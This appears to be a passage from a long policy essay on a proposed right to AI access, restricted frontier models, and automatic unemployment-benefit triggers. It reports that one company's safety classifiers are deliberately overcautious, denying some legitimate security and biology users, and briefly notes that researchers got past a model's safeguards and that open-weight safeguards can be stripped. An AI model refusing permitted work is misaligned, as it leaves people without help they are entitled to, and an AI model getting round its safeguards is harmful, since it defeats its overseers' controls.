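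The cost is not public. Illum reports that Schembri refused to publish the agreement because it contains commercially sensitive information, though he offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked. ChatGPT Plus normally costs €23 a month in Malta, according to Heise's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*, so 32,000 yearly subscriptions would come to about €8.8 million at list price. That is a rough ceiling, and Malta may well have paid far less. When the year ends, users must pay for themselves or go back to the free version, according to Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*.

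Singapore's offer is shorter. Singaporeans who take selected AI courses under SkillsFuture, the national training program, get six months of free premium AI tools from the second half of 2026, according to The Star's *Singaporeans to receive free premium AI subscriptions from second half of 2026* (2026). The manpower minister, Tan See Leng, compared AI to a language that people become fluent in by using it. Before the government named the tools, Mothership (2026) calculated that six months of one well-known AI service would be worth S$66, S$180 or S$1,800, depending on the tier, so the value of "premium AI" could vary by a factor of 27.

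Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered free AI subscriptions to only 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). OpenAI describes its work in Estonia as support for the national education system, which differs from a subscription for every resident, although Estonia is sometimes grouped with countries that offer subscriptions.

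Companies run similar schemes without government involvement. In Singapore, the ride-hailing company Grab and OpenAI have begun a two-year program of AI training and free ChatGPT subscriptions for gig workers and merchants. About 50 women who drive or deliver for a living attended the first workshop (Koh, 2026, *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers*).

The offers in Malta and Singapore both expire and require a course first, so they look more like a training benefit with a free trial than a right. The course requirement directs the money to people who have shown some interest and learned a little. But a right that people must qualify for is likely to miss those with the least time or confidence, who may need it most.

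### What it would cost in the United States

According to *Malta Introduces Free AI Courses and Subscriptions*, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in May 2026, or $240 a year. At that price, buying a subscription for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $65 billion a year. That is a little under 1% of the federal budget, which Crews puts at $7 trillion. Each year's cost would be about one and a half times the $42 billion that Congress set aside for its entire program to extend broadband.

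The bill depends mostly on which AI the government buys. It could pay for use by the token instead of buying subscriptions. Suppose that each adult had a monthly allowance of two million tokens of input and half a million of output, which is enough for the AI to write about four novels' worth of text. At the prices OpenAI announced when it cut the cost of Luna, the options would look like this:

| Baseline | Yearly cost per adult | Yearly cost for 270 million adults |
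|---|---|---|
| Token allowance, GPT-5.6 Luna | $12 | $3.2 billion |
| Token allowance, GPT-5.6 Terra (a more expensive model) | $120 | $32 billion |
| ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month | $240 | $65 billion |
| ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month | $2,400 | $648 billion |

The Luna allowance would have cost five times as much before the price cut. The allowance covers only the model, so the government would still have to pay for an app, customer support and training. Agents would also use it up much faster than a chatbot would, because they plan, check their work and try again. If the baseline includes agents, as OpenAI now suggests, the lowest cost estimate in the table is probably too low.

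Low take-up would also reduce the cost. If only 5.6% of American adults claimed a Plus subscription, matching Malta's rate, the cost would be about $3.6 billion, but a program intended for everyone would reach only one adult in 18.

All of these subsidies would be revenue for AI companies, which is a reason to distrust the proposals when an AI company makes them. Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's paper a "policymercial," meaning advertising in the form of policy. Altman has also described a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter" (Tom's Guide, *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'*). Some of his critics object that the companies built their models from the text and art of millions of people without paying them, and now want to charge the same people to use the models.

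A subsidy can be worthwhile even if companies profit from it. Food stamps bring money to supermarkets and still feed people. A subsidy should be judged by whether the public gets a good price and something it would not otherwise have had. A government buying for 270 million people could demand a large discount. It could also give people vouchers to spend with any provider, so that companies had to compete for them. Malta does this to a limited extent by offering a choice between two products, but its contract is secret, so taxpayers can't tell what they paid. A subsidy for everyone would also inevitably spend some money on people who already subscribe or are content with a free version.

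### How much would access help?

Many people already use AI for free. OpenAI reports that about one in six internet users worldwide uses ChatGPT every week, and most of its users are on free tiers. Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa* reports that more than 91% of students surveyed by Malta's education regulator said they used AI weekly. Free access may help explain why so few Maltese residents have claimed a better version. Others may not have wanted to take a course or may not have heard of the offer, so the low take-up does not prove that free tools are good enough.

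OpenAI's data on its business customers suggest that companies with similar tools can get different results, so lack of access is probably not the main problem. In January 2026, the tenth of firms that used its AI most produced 2.6 times as much AI output per active user as a typical firm, and by June they produced 8.3 times as much. Output is a poor measure of value, since a company can generate a lot of useless text, and the heaviest users will always be ahead of the middle. But the gap more than tripled in five months, even though all the firms were paying customers. OpenAI thinks the leaders had better training, had connected AI to their own information and had reorganized their work around it. It calls such differences a "conversion gap" and says access alone will not close it.

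This is a strong argument for spending more on training and less on subscriptions, though a two-hour course is unlikely to be enough. Malta's figures show how many people finished the course, but not whether it changed what they do. OpenAI's business data suggest that people need help within their particular jobs, which is slower and more expensive to provide than an online course.

A legal right could still matter to people who are satisfied with free AI today. Companies offer free tiers because it suits them, and they can limit or withdraw them when it no longer does. A duty to maintain a baseline level of access would protect people against that. It would cost little until companies cut back their free tiers, which is about when people would need it. A guarantee is more useful than a subsidy for this purpose, but it needs the legal details that OpenAI has left out.

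None of this does much for someone whose job the same AI system now does. The bookkeeper could use AI to start a business, and OpenAI estimates that at least 4 million Americans have used ChatGPT to help them run, start or plan one. But that estimate includes people who have only planned a business, and it doesn't show how many of the 4 million earn a living from one.

Her larger problem is that her clients have access too. Suppose she used to charge a shop $300 a month. If a $20 subscription can do nearly all of the work, the shop won't keep paying her $300 for it, however productive she has become. She can charge only for what the AI doesn't supply, such as checking the accounts, taking responsibility for mistakes, or knowing the owner well enough to notice that something is wrong. That may be worth a lot now, and OpenAI expects judgment and responsibility to become more valuable as agents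 do more of the routine work.

A superintelligent AI would also do most of the checking better than she could, leaving less of the work for her. But her access to AI would become more valuable for everything other than earning money, such as understanding her medical results or contesting an eviction.

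## Would the public get the most powerful systems?

OpenAI's proposed right to AI covers only a useful baseline. Gardels quotes the company as saying that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models." Superintelligence could therefore exist without most people ever using it directly.

The company restricts access for safety reasons, withholding a few dangerous abilities from nearly everyone. But high prices also prevent people who can't pay from using the systems' general abilities.

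### Why wide access can be dangerous

A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its software or help a criminal break into it, and the two requests may look the same. People planning a serious attack have usually needed skilled help. In the physicist Anthony Aguirre's example, someone who wants a chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal (*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*). A capable AI that obeyed any user would remove the need for that help.

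The number of users matters because very few people would want to do this. If one person in a million did, a model with 300 million users would have about 300 of them, while a few hundred vetted organizations would probably have none.

The models of 2026 have made this a practical concern. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model wrote an attack on a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, far less time than many organizations take to install a fix. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can discover unknown flaws and attack through them, even where defenses are strong, and nobody has to direct it at every stage. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. That rating calls for stronger safeguards while the company is still developing a model as well as before release.

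Biology raises the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a test in which the company's models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The skill could help researchers deliver treatments, but Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

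### How companies ration access

Anthropic deals with this by offering one model in two versions. Everyone can use Claude Fable 5, which was released on June 9, 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests, and a weaker model answers any that concern cybersecurity or most areas of biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported roughly 200 partner organizations in more than 15 countries.

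At launch, Fable gave the public about the same performance as Mythos in more than 95% of sessions. The weaker model was used in the rest. This mainly affects people with legitimate questions about security or biology, because Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious.

Organizations can now apply for the restricted abilities through two verification programs, one for security teams and one for life scientists (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Independent researchers may find it hard to qualify. Vetted users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

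Some customers can benefit from a restricted model without having full access to it. Businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plans can have Mythos 5 scan their own software for flaws and suggest repairs, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

OpenAI has relied more on staged releases. In June it gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, 2026). The Trump administration had asked for the restriction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went to selected organizations in September, with paying customers and developers, but not free ChatGPT users, due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI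 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

| 2026 | Model | Vetted users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberdefenders and providers of critical software | No access |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos, with some safeguards lifted | Fable, with safeguards |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved partners | Access later |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organizations, with advanced cybersecurity features for a group of testers | Paying customers and developers soon afterward |
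| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Mythos, through verification programs | Fable, with safeguards |

Price and computing capacity also limit access. Anthropic at first planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for use, because it expected high demand and was unsure it would have enough computing power. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. At those prices, the token allowance used earlier to estimate the cost of a baseline would cost $432 a year per adult, 36 times as much as with GPT-5.6 Luna. Covering all American adults would cost about $117 billion a year, which a government might not want to pay even if it decided Fable was safe for everyone.

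### Government power to block a model

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Its account is self-interested, but the government lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they now need to check AI users' nationality. A right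 to AI would not protect people from such an order unless the law creating the right also limited the government's power to suspend it.

Anthropic nevertheless wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its objection was that the June order did not follow a transparent, fair process set out in law. Its Advanced AI Framework, published two days earlier, describes what such a process could look like. Anthropic (2026) would apply it to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The process would have four steps:

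1. The developer tests its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.
2. It publishes the results and the safeguards it has adopted.
3. An independent evaluator reviews that assessment, with access to the developer's most capable models.
4. A government agency acts if the developer or evaluator has not done this work properly, or if either finds a significant risk of catastrophe.

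The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or barring it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Amodei compares the system to the certification of aircraft. OpenAI's rival proposal is weaker on this point because its outside evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

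All of the framework's enforcement powers restrict access. None would make a company release a safe model, keep it available or sell it at a price most people could afford. A developer could pass every test and then reserve its best system for a few rich customers.

### Why a baseline might not be enough

When people use AI to compete with each other, how much it helps them depends on how good it is compared with the other side's. If two companies bid for a contract, a better proposal from one lowers the other's chances. The same is true of opponents in a lawsuit or traders who bet on opposite outcomes. By contrast, a basic electricity supply is useful whatever other people have, because a neighbor's brighter lamp doesn't make yours dimmer.

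AI companies accept at least part of this argument. Anthropic's *Policy* page warns that a few companies or countries "could lock in advantages that leave others behind." Amodei relies on the same reasoning in proposing that people in a legal dispute with the government get AI as good as the government's. His proposal would not cover disputes with a landlord, an employer or an insurer.

Anthropic's benchmark results show how a small difference in quality can become a larger one in a contest. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the grading criteria and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, met 61.5%. The test also gives each model an Elo rating, a measure from chess that predicts how often one side will beat the other. Fable 5.2 leads by 116 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about two comparisons in three.

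The gap is much wider on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. Fable 5.2 is the strongest model overall, but Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating on the office-work test, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows.

To see what a gap might mean in practice, suppose that the bookkeeper sues her landlord over a $3,000 deposit. Assume for now that only the strength of each side's case preparation matters, and that her chance of winning is

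her strength / (her strength + his strength)

If basic AI doubles a person's strength and the best AI quadruples it, the results are:

| Situation | Her strength | His strength | Her chance | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 1 | 1 | 50% | $1,500 |
| Only he has AI, and it is the best | 1 | 4 | 20% | $600 |
| She has basic AI, he has the best | 2 | 4 | 33% | $1,000 |
| Both have the best | 4 | 4 | 50% | $1,500 |

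The baseline is worth $400 to her, but she is still $500 worse off than when neither of them had AI. The best AI would only bring her back to where she started, and both sides would now be paying for it.

These numbers exaggerate the problem, because courts also consider law and evidence. If the lease is clear and the tenant has photographs of a clean apartment, she mainly needs to know her rights, file on time and present the photographs. A basic model can help with all three, and a brilliant argument from the landlord's AI may not change the result. The gap would matter more if the lease were ambiguous or if the landlord could send her more documents than her monthly allowance would let her analyze. Even if both used the same model, he would have an advantage if he could afford to have it draft his case a hundred times and choose the best version.

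Baseline AI access would probably be enough for many simple legal disputes but too little for complicated ones. A court could reduce the inequality between the two sides by limiting the length of filings or lending both sides the same AI. Either measure would be cheaper than giving everyone the best model all the time.

Other contests have different remedies. If the bookkeeper loses a contract to a firm with better AI, she loses the income, but the customer at least gets better or cheaper work. In financial markets, she can avoid trading against stronger systems by holding a broad investment fund, but she can't avoid looking for work as easily.

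### What people gain without the best model

People want AI for many things that don't involve competing with others. If a model correctly explains a patient's medical results, the explanation is just as useful to her even if a richer patient has a better model. The same is true when she uses a model to learn a language or get help with a form.

People can also benefit from systems they never use. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source software. Everyone who uses a repaired program is safer. A patient could also take a medicine that a laboratory designed with Mythos without having access to the model. These benefits are a good argument for letting vetted experts use restricted models, as long as the results reach the public at a reasonable price.

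### Delayed access and open-weight models

Companies can also delay access without denying it. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a safeguarded model of the same class to the public in June, at less than half the price. By November, it had cut the price by another 20%. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same month as Astra, saying they would "help distribute the benefits" of the new generation (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*).

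A short delay in public access does little harm to someone who wants help with a form, but it can put people at a lasting disadvantage when they compete with those who got access first. If the public always gets a model three months after large companies do, its model keeps improving but never catches up. The delay matters more when AI is advancing quickly. One new version of Fable more than doubled the score on the freelance projects, so even a brief delay can leave people with a much weaker system.

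Open-weight models give people access that doesn't depend on one company's permission. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't withdraw it or raise its price. People can run it themselves or choose among competing hosts. Universities, libraries or a public AI service could run it for people without powerful computers.

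The three-month figure is a limited measure of public access. Raschka based it on benchmark scores and compared open models with the closed ones on sale, so the gap with the strongest unreleased systems must be larger. The gap could also widen if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists the performance of open systems relative to closed ones among the critical uncertainties about AI's future.

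Open weights also make safety restrictions harder to maintain. Aguirre points out that users can usually remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. He doubts open models would do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, give more weight to the danger of concentration. In a passage a reader quoted in a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, they argue that limiting the spread of AI might help contain a superintelligence but would increase market concentration. Open models would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but they could also release a superintelligence that nobody controlled. They doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work. Their argument suggests that open weights are well suited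 to providing baseline access but not superintelligence.

### Proposals to hold back superintelligence

Some proposals would avoid unequal access to superintelligence by barring its development for now. Aguirre wants to prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman capability. He would allow "Tool AI," which lacks at least one of these properties or remains under reliable human control. Examples include a program that is superhuman at predicting protein shapes but can do nothing else, and a general assistant that leaves important decisions to people.

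Aguirre expects tools to provide most of what people want from AI, including faster medical research. He accepts that some cures would take longer, but argues that waiting is better because people could still build superintelligence later if they learned to do it safely. Public, nonprofit or certified commercial services would offer people assistants legally required to put their users' interests first. Access to riskier tools would still depend on how dangerous they were.

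In the deposit dispute, this would help the bookkeeper because her AI assistant could not secretly favor the company that made it, and the landlord's AI could exceed hers only up to a limit. But that limit would be hard to set in 2026. Fable and Astra are already general systems that can work for long periods without help and exceed most experts at some tasks. A strict version of Aguirre's rule might take away tools that the public already has.

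The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different plan in July 2026. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, a course the group recommends and calls "Plan A." Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that governments would monitor large data centers and limit dangerous training runs, but people and companies could keep using existing systems and building products with them. AI research would also become public, so a leading company could no longer keep its methods secret. That would help competitors catch up, though they would still need the computers to run a model.

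*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s and development pauses once it can outperform top human experts. The public would therefore not be limited to 2026-level AI until 2040. Economic growth is extremely fast even before the pause, so people would still need a safety net, and those without good access to AI could still fall behind.

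Both proposals would give governments great power over how capable AI could become. One reader at Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop the people in charge from creating an artificial shortage and profiting from it. Publishing the research would make such abuse easier to notice, but it would not let anyone else raise the limit. Plan A puts the chance that something like the plan will happen at only 5 to 20%.

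## How would a safety net that expands automatically work?

In most American recessions, Congress has had to vote for extra unemployment benefits, sometimes several times, while people who had run out of money waited. With an adaptive safety net, lawmakers would choose a trigger in advance, consisting of a measure of job disruption and a threshold. Benefits would then expand and shrink without new legislation each time, as Quartz notes.

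### OpenAI's plan, step by step

OpenAI gives only an outline, which Crews quotes at more length. It has five steps:

1. The government repairs existing programs, such as unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security, so that they work quickly and for large numbers of people.
2. It chooses measures of disruption, which cover job quality as well as unemployment.
3. It sets a threshold for each measure.
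4. When a measure passes its threshold, a prepared package starts: longer or more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash, wage insurance and training vouchers.
5. The package phases out as conditions stabilize.

Suppose the bookkeeper loses her job soon after the package starts. The cash pays her rent while her state processes her claim. Her unemployment benefits then last longer than the usual maximum of 26 weeks, and a voucher pays for a course. If her next job pays less, she gets wage insurance.

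The newsletter essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* calls automatic triggers "a genuinely interesting policy design idea" but objects that OpenAI names no measures, thresholds or source of money. The package would cost the most when many people had stopped paying taxes on wages. Each percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million Americans. Paying each of them $450 a week for a year would cost about $40 billion, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would cost about $240 billion a year, not counting any other cash payments, training or wage insurance.

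In August, OpenAI gave grants to outside groups working on some of the missing details, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A commission run by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, will match signs of disruption to prepared policies. Results are due in 2027.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is more specific. It chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because governments measure it regularly and most people understand it.

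| Tier | Unemployment | Main response | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Capital accounts | Wage insurance, training grants, job matching, easier licensing, tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, starting automatically and uniformly across states | Aid to hard-hit industries, monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
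| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement | Larger wage insurance, broader monthly payments, public investment in care and community work, new taxes, possibly a basic income |

In Tier 2, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that slow the pace at which companies replace workers. These would have to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

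In Tier 3, Anthropic would also move everyone toward a common minimum payment. Unemployment insurance normally pays people in proportion to their old wages, which makes sense for a few months because they have mortgages and other commitments based on those wages. Anthropic thinks wage-based payments become hard to justify when people are out of work for years.

Some tools from the first two tiers would end if the third took effect. They help people keep jobs or find new ones, but if jobs became permanently scarce, they could entrench the link between income and employment when society needed to loosen it. For example, during a short disruption, the tax credit for retaining workers stops a company from dismissing people it will soon need. If the disruption were permanent, the public would keep paying companies to employ people, and those without an employer would get nothing from the credit.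 Anthropic's plan only partly applies this reasoning, because it makes wage insurance more generous in Tier 3, though only people who have found a job can claim it.

The tiers may also start too late. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, practically all of the growth goes to capital, but unemployment reaches only 11.9%. That is below the American rate of 14.8% in April 2020 and far below the peak of about 25% in 1933, so the scenario would put the country in Tier 2. The substantial scenario, with 4.6% unemployment, would not move it past Tier 1. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and the labor share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

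### Running a trigger on a past recession

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill that would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%.

A simplified version of that rule pays benefits for 52 weeks whenever the latest national unemployment rate is at least 8.5%, and for 26 weeks otherwise. The table applies it to the recession that began in December 2007, using the rates the government first published, and compares the 8.5% threshold with two others.

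| Threshold | Switches on | Months after the recession began | Switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | November 2008 | 11 | May 2014 |
| 8.5% | April 2009 | 16 | February 2012 |
| 10% | November 2009 | 23 | February 2010 |

By the time the 8.5% rule would have switched on, employers had cut more than five million jobs. Someone who lost a job in January 2008 would have used up 26 weeks of benefits in July and then waited nine months for the extension. Congress acted sooner, extending benefits at the end of June 2008, when unemployment was still below 6%, and it eventually let people in the worst-hit states collect for up to 99 weeks. The rule would also have switched off when about 5.5 million people had been out of work for more than six months, whereas Congress kept its program going until the end of 2013.

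A 10% threshold would have done even worse, starting help five months after the recession ended and stopping it three months later. Anthropic gives "about 10%" as a guide, but a law would need an exact number.

The 8.5% rule works better in a sudden crisis. In 2020, it would have switched on in May, after one month of mass layoffs, and off in September. It would never have switched on in the recessions of 1990 and 2001, when unemployment peaked at 7.8% and 6.3%. A law could reduce these problems by adding shorter extensions that start at lower unemployment rates.

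Another solution is to measure how fast unemployment is rising instead of how high it is. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Her rule would have triggered payments in the spring of 2008, about a year before the 8.5% rule. But it can give false alarms, as it did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed.

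The cost of a false alarm depends on which payments it triggers. Longer unemployment benefits cost little in a healthy economy because most people find work before they need the extra weeks, whereas cash for every household costs the same whether or not there is a recession. It would therefore make sense to use a sensitive trigger for longer benefits and a stricter one for cash payments.

The United States has an automatic program, called Extended Benefits, that shows another way a trigger can fail. One of its triggers generally requires a state's unemployment rate to be at least 6.5% and at least 1.1 times the rate in the same months of one of the two previous years. If unemployment rose to 9% and stayed there, the second condition would eventually no longer be met and the extra benefits would stop. Congress had to relax this condition temporarily after the 2007–09 recession. A rule like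 this would work particularly badly if AI caused lasting job losses.

A trigger also needs a backup for missing data. The government has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a 43-day shutdown prevented it from surveying households, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Unemployment Rises to Four-Year High* (2025), so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) compares November's rate of 4.6% with September's.

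### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The official unemployment rate counts people without a job only if they have recently looked for one or are waiting to be recalled from a layoff. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the rate fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

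Economists disagreed about whether this was bad news. Rainey quotes one who called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes another, Dean Baker, who pointed out that the economy needs few new jobs when net immigration is close to zero. The labor force had shrunk by a million over the year. Even if all of those people wanted work, which is unlikely, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%, too low to activate a trigger set at 5% or above.

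AI could also displace many people without producing high unemployment. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will temporarily displace more than 9% of US workers over ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.9% of the workforce a year. If each person needed six months to find a new job, about 0.45% would be out of work for this reason at any one time. Unemployment would rise from 4% to about 4.5%, so more than 15 million people could lose their jobs without setting off any of the triggers above.

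Windfall Trust therefore suggests watching hiring and labor force participation. Hiring is the better early signal for young people, because companies often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. That matches what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among workers aged 22 to 25. But hiring also slows when interest rates rise or companies feel uncertain, so a trigger based on it would give more false alarms.

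Even with a good trigger, an automatic expansion can miss young people. State unemployment insurance generally requires a recent work history, so doubling how long benefits last wouldn't help a graduate who has never found a first job. Freelancers usually don't qualify either. Anthropic's proposed monthly payment for people who can't find a first job would help these graduates, but only in Tier 2.

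### Why "caused by AI" is a poor test

A trigger could count only job losses caused by AI, which sounds fairer if AI companies pay for the benefits, but it can be hard to tell whether AI caused even one layoff. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer loses a big customer, cuts three jobs and buys an AI system to handle the remaining work. The company might have kept her if it hadn't bought the system, but it might not have bought the system if it hadn't lost the customer.

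National statistics have the same problem. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that tariffs, oil prices, consumer confidence and pandemic overhiring all affect layoffs, and that existing trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations exposed to AI, rather than direct evidence that AI was the main cause. Jobs that companies never advertise are even harder to count.

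Employers could report whether AI caused their layoffs, as a bipartisan bill in Congress would require, but they have reasons to overstate or understate its role. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, a practice called "AI washing." If AI layoffs led to a tax or bad publicity, the same company might blame weak sales. Better data would still help governments see which occupations are losing jobs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a senator from each party is pressing for such data.

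The United States has tried tying benefits to the cause of a job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave training and income support to people who lost jobs because of foreign trade, but groups of workers first had to petition the Labor Department to certify that trade was the cause. The program stopped accepting new petitions in 2022. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI risks repeating this mistake by offering help for "industry-specific displacement." The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors helping people who lose a job for any reason.

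They are right about basic income support, since the bookkeeper's rent is the same however she lost her job. The case for targeting retraining is stronger, because a bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing may need a new career, while one laid off in a temporary slump needs a new employer. The Progressive Policy Institute, another of OpenAI's grantees, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay out after broad changes in an occupation. If employment in bookkeeping fell by, say, 15% in two years, every bookkeeper who lost a job could qualify without proving why.

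### Do longer benefits discourage work?

People might search less hard for a job if benefits last longer. This is difficult to test by comparing states, because states extend benefits when jobs are already scarce. But triggers use early estimates of a state's unemployment rate, which statisticians later revise, so some states had extended benefits because of a measurement error. A 2019 study by Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, which Anthropic cites, compared these states with others that had similar job markets but had not extended benefits. The comparison implied that the extensions after 2007 raised national unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

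Research using bank records from the pandemic likewise found that larger benefits only slightly slowed people's return to work. Benefits also help people keep shopping and paying rent. Ganong and Noel (2019) found that household spending fell by about 12% when people's benefits ran out, even though the date was predictable.

These results come from periods when jobs were unusually hard to find, so a year of benefits could discourage work more in a strong economy. That supports tying the length of benefits to economic conditions. Marinescu (2025) points out in *Resilient by Design* that discouraging people from searching matters less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce.

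### What went wrong in the pandemic

OpenAI is right to begin with repairs to the existing safety net. In the spring of 2020, new unemployment claims jumped from about 200,000 a week to around six million. Anthropic describes how old state computer systems were overwhelmed, took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud alone at $100 billion to $135 billion.

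The old computers also affected how much people received. Lawmakers had considered replacing each worker's full wage, but many states couldn't calculate individual amounts quickly enough. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned and many higher-paid workers much less.

An automatic trigger can remove the wait for Congress, but it would not have prevented any of this, because people would still wait for their state to pay. OpenAI's package is also more complicated than the one that overwhelmed the states, since wage insurance requires officials to check each person's old and new salaries and keep checking the new one. Sending cash quickly is much easier if the government already has people's bank details, so it would be sensible to collect them before a crisis.

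### A wage insurance payment

Suppose that the bookkeeper earned $60,000 and takes a new job at $40,000. Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance that paid half of the lost wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Under that formula, her yearly loss of $20,000 would entitle her to

50% × ($60,000 − $40,000) = $10,000 a year

or about $192 a week. She would reach the limit after one year.

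| | Pay | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old job | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| New job, first year | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Second year, with the $10,000 limit | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Second year, without a limit | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Third year | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The payment makes it easier for her to accept the job instead of holding out for $60,000, but it also gives her less reason to look for a slightly better one. If she found a job at $46,000, her wage insurance would fall to $7,000 a year, so the $6,000 raise would increase her income by only $3,000 while the payments lasted.

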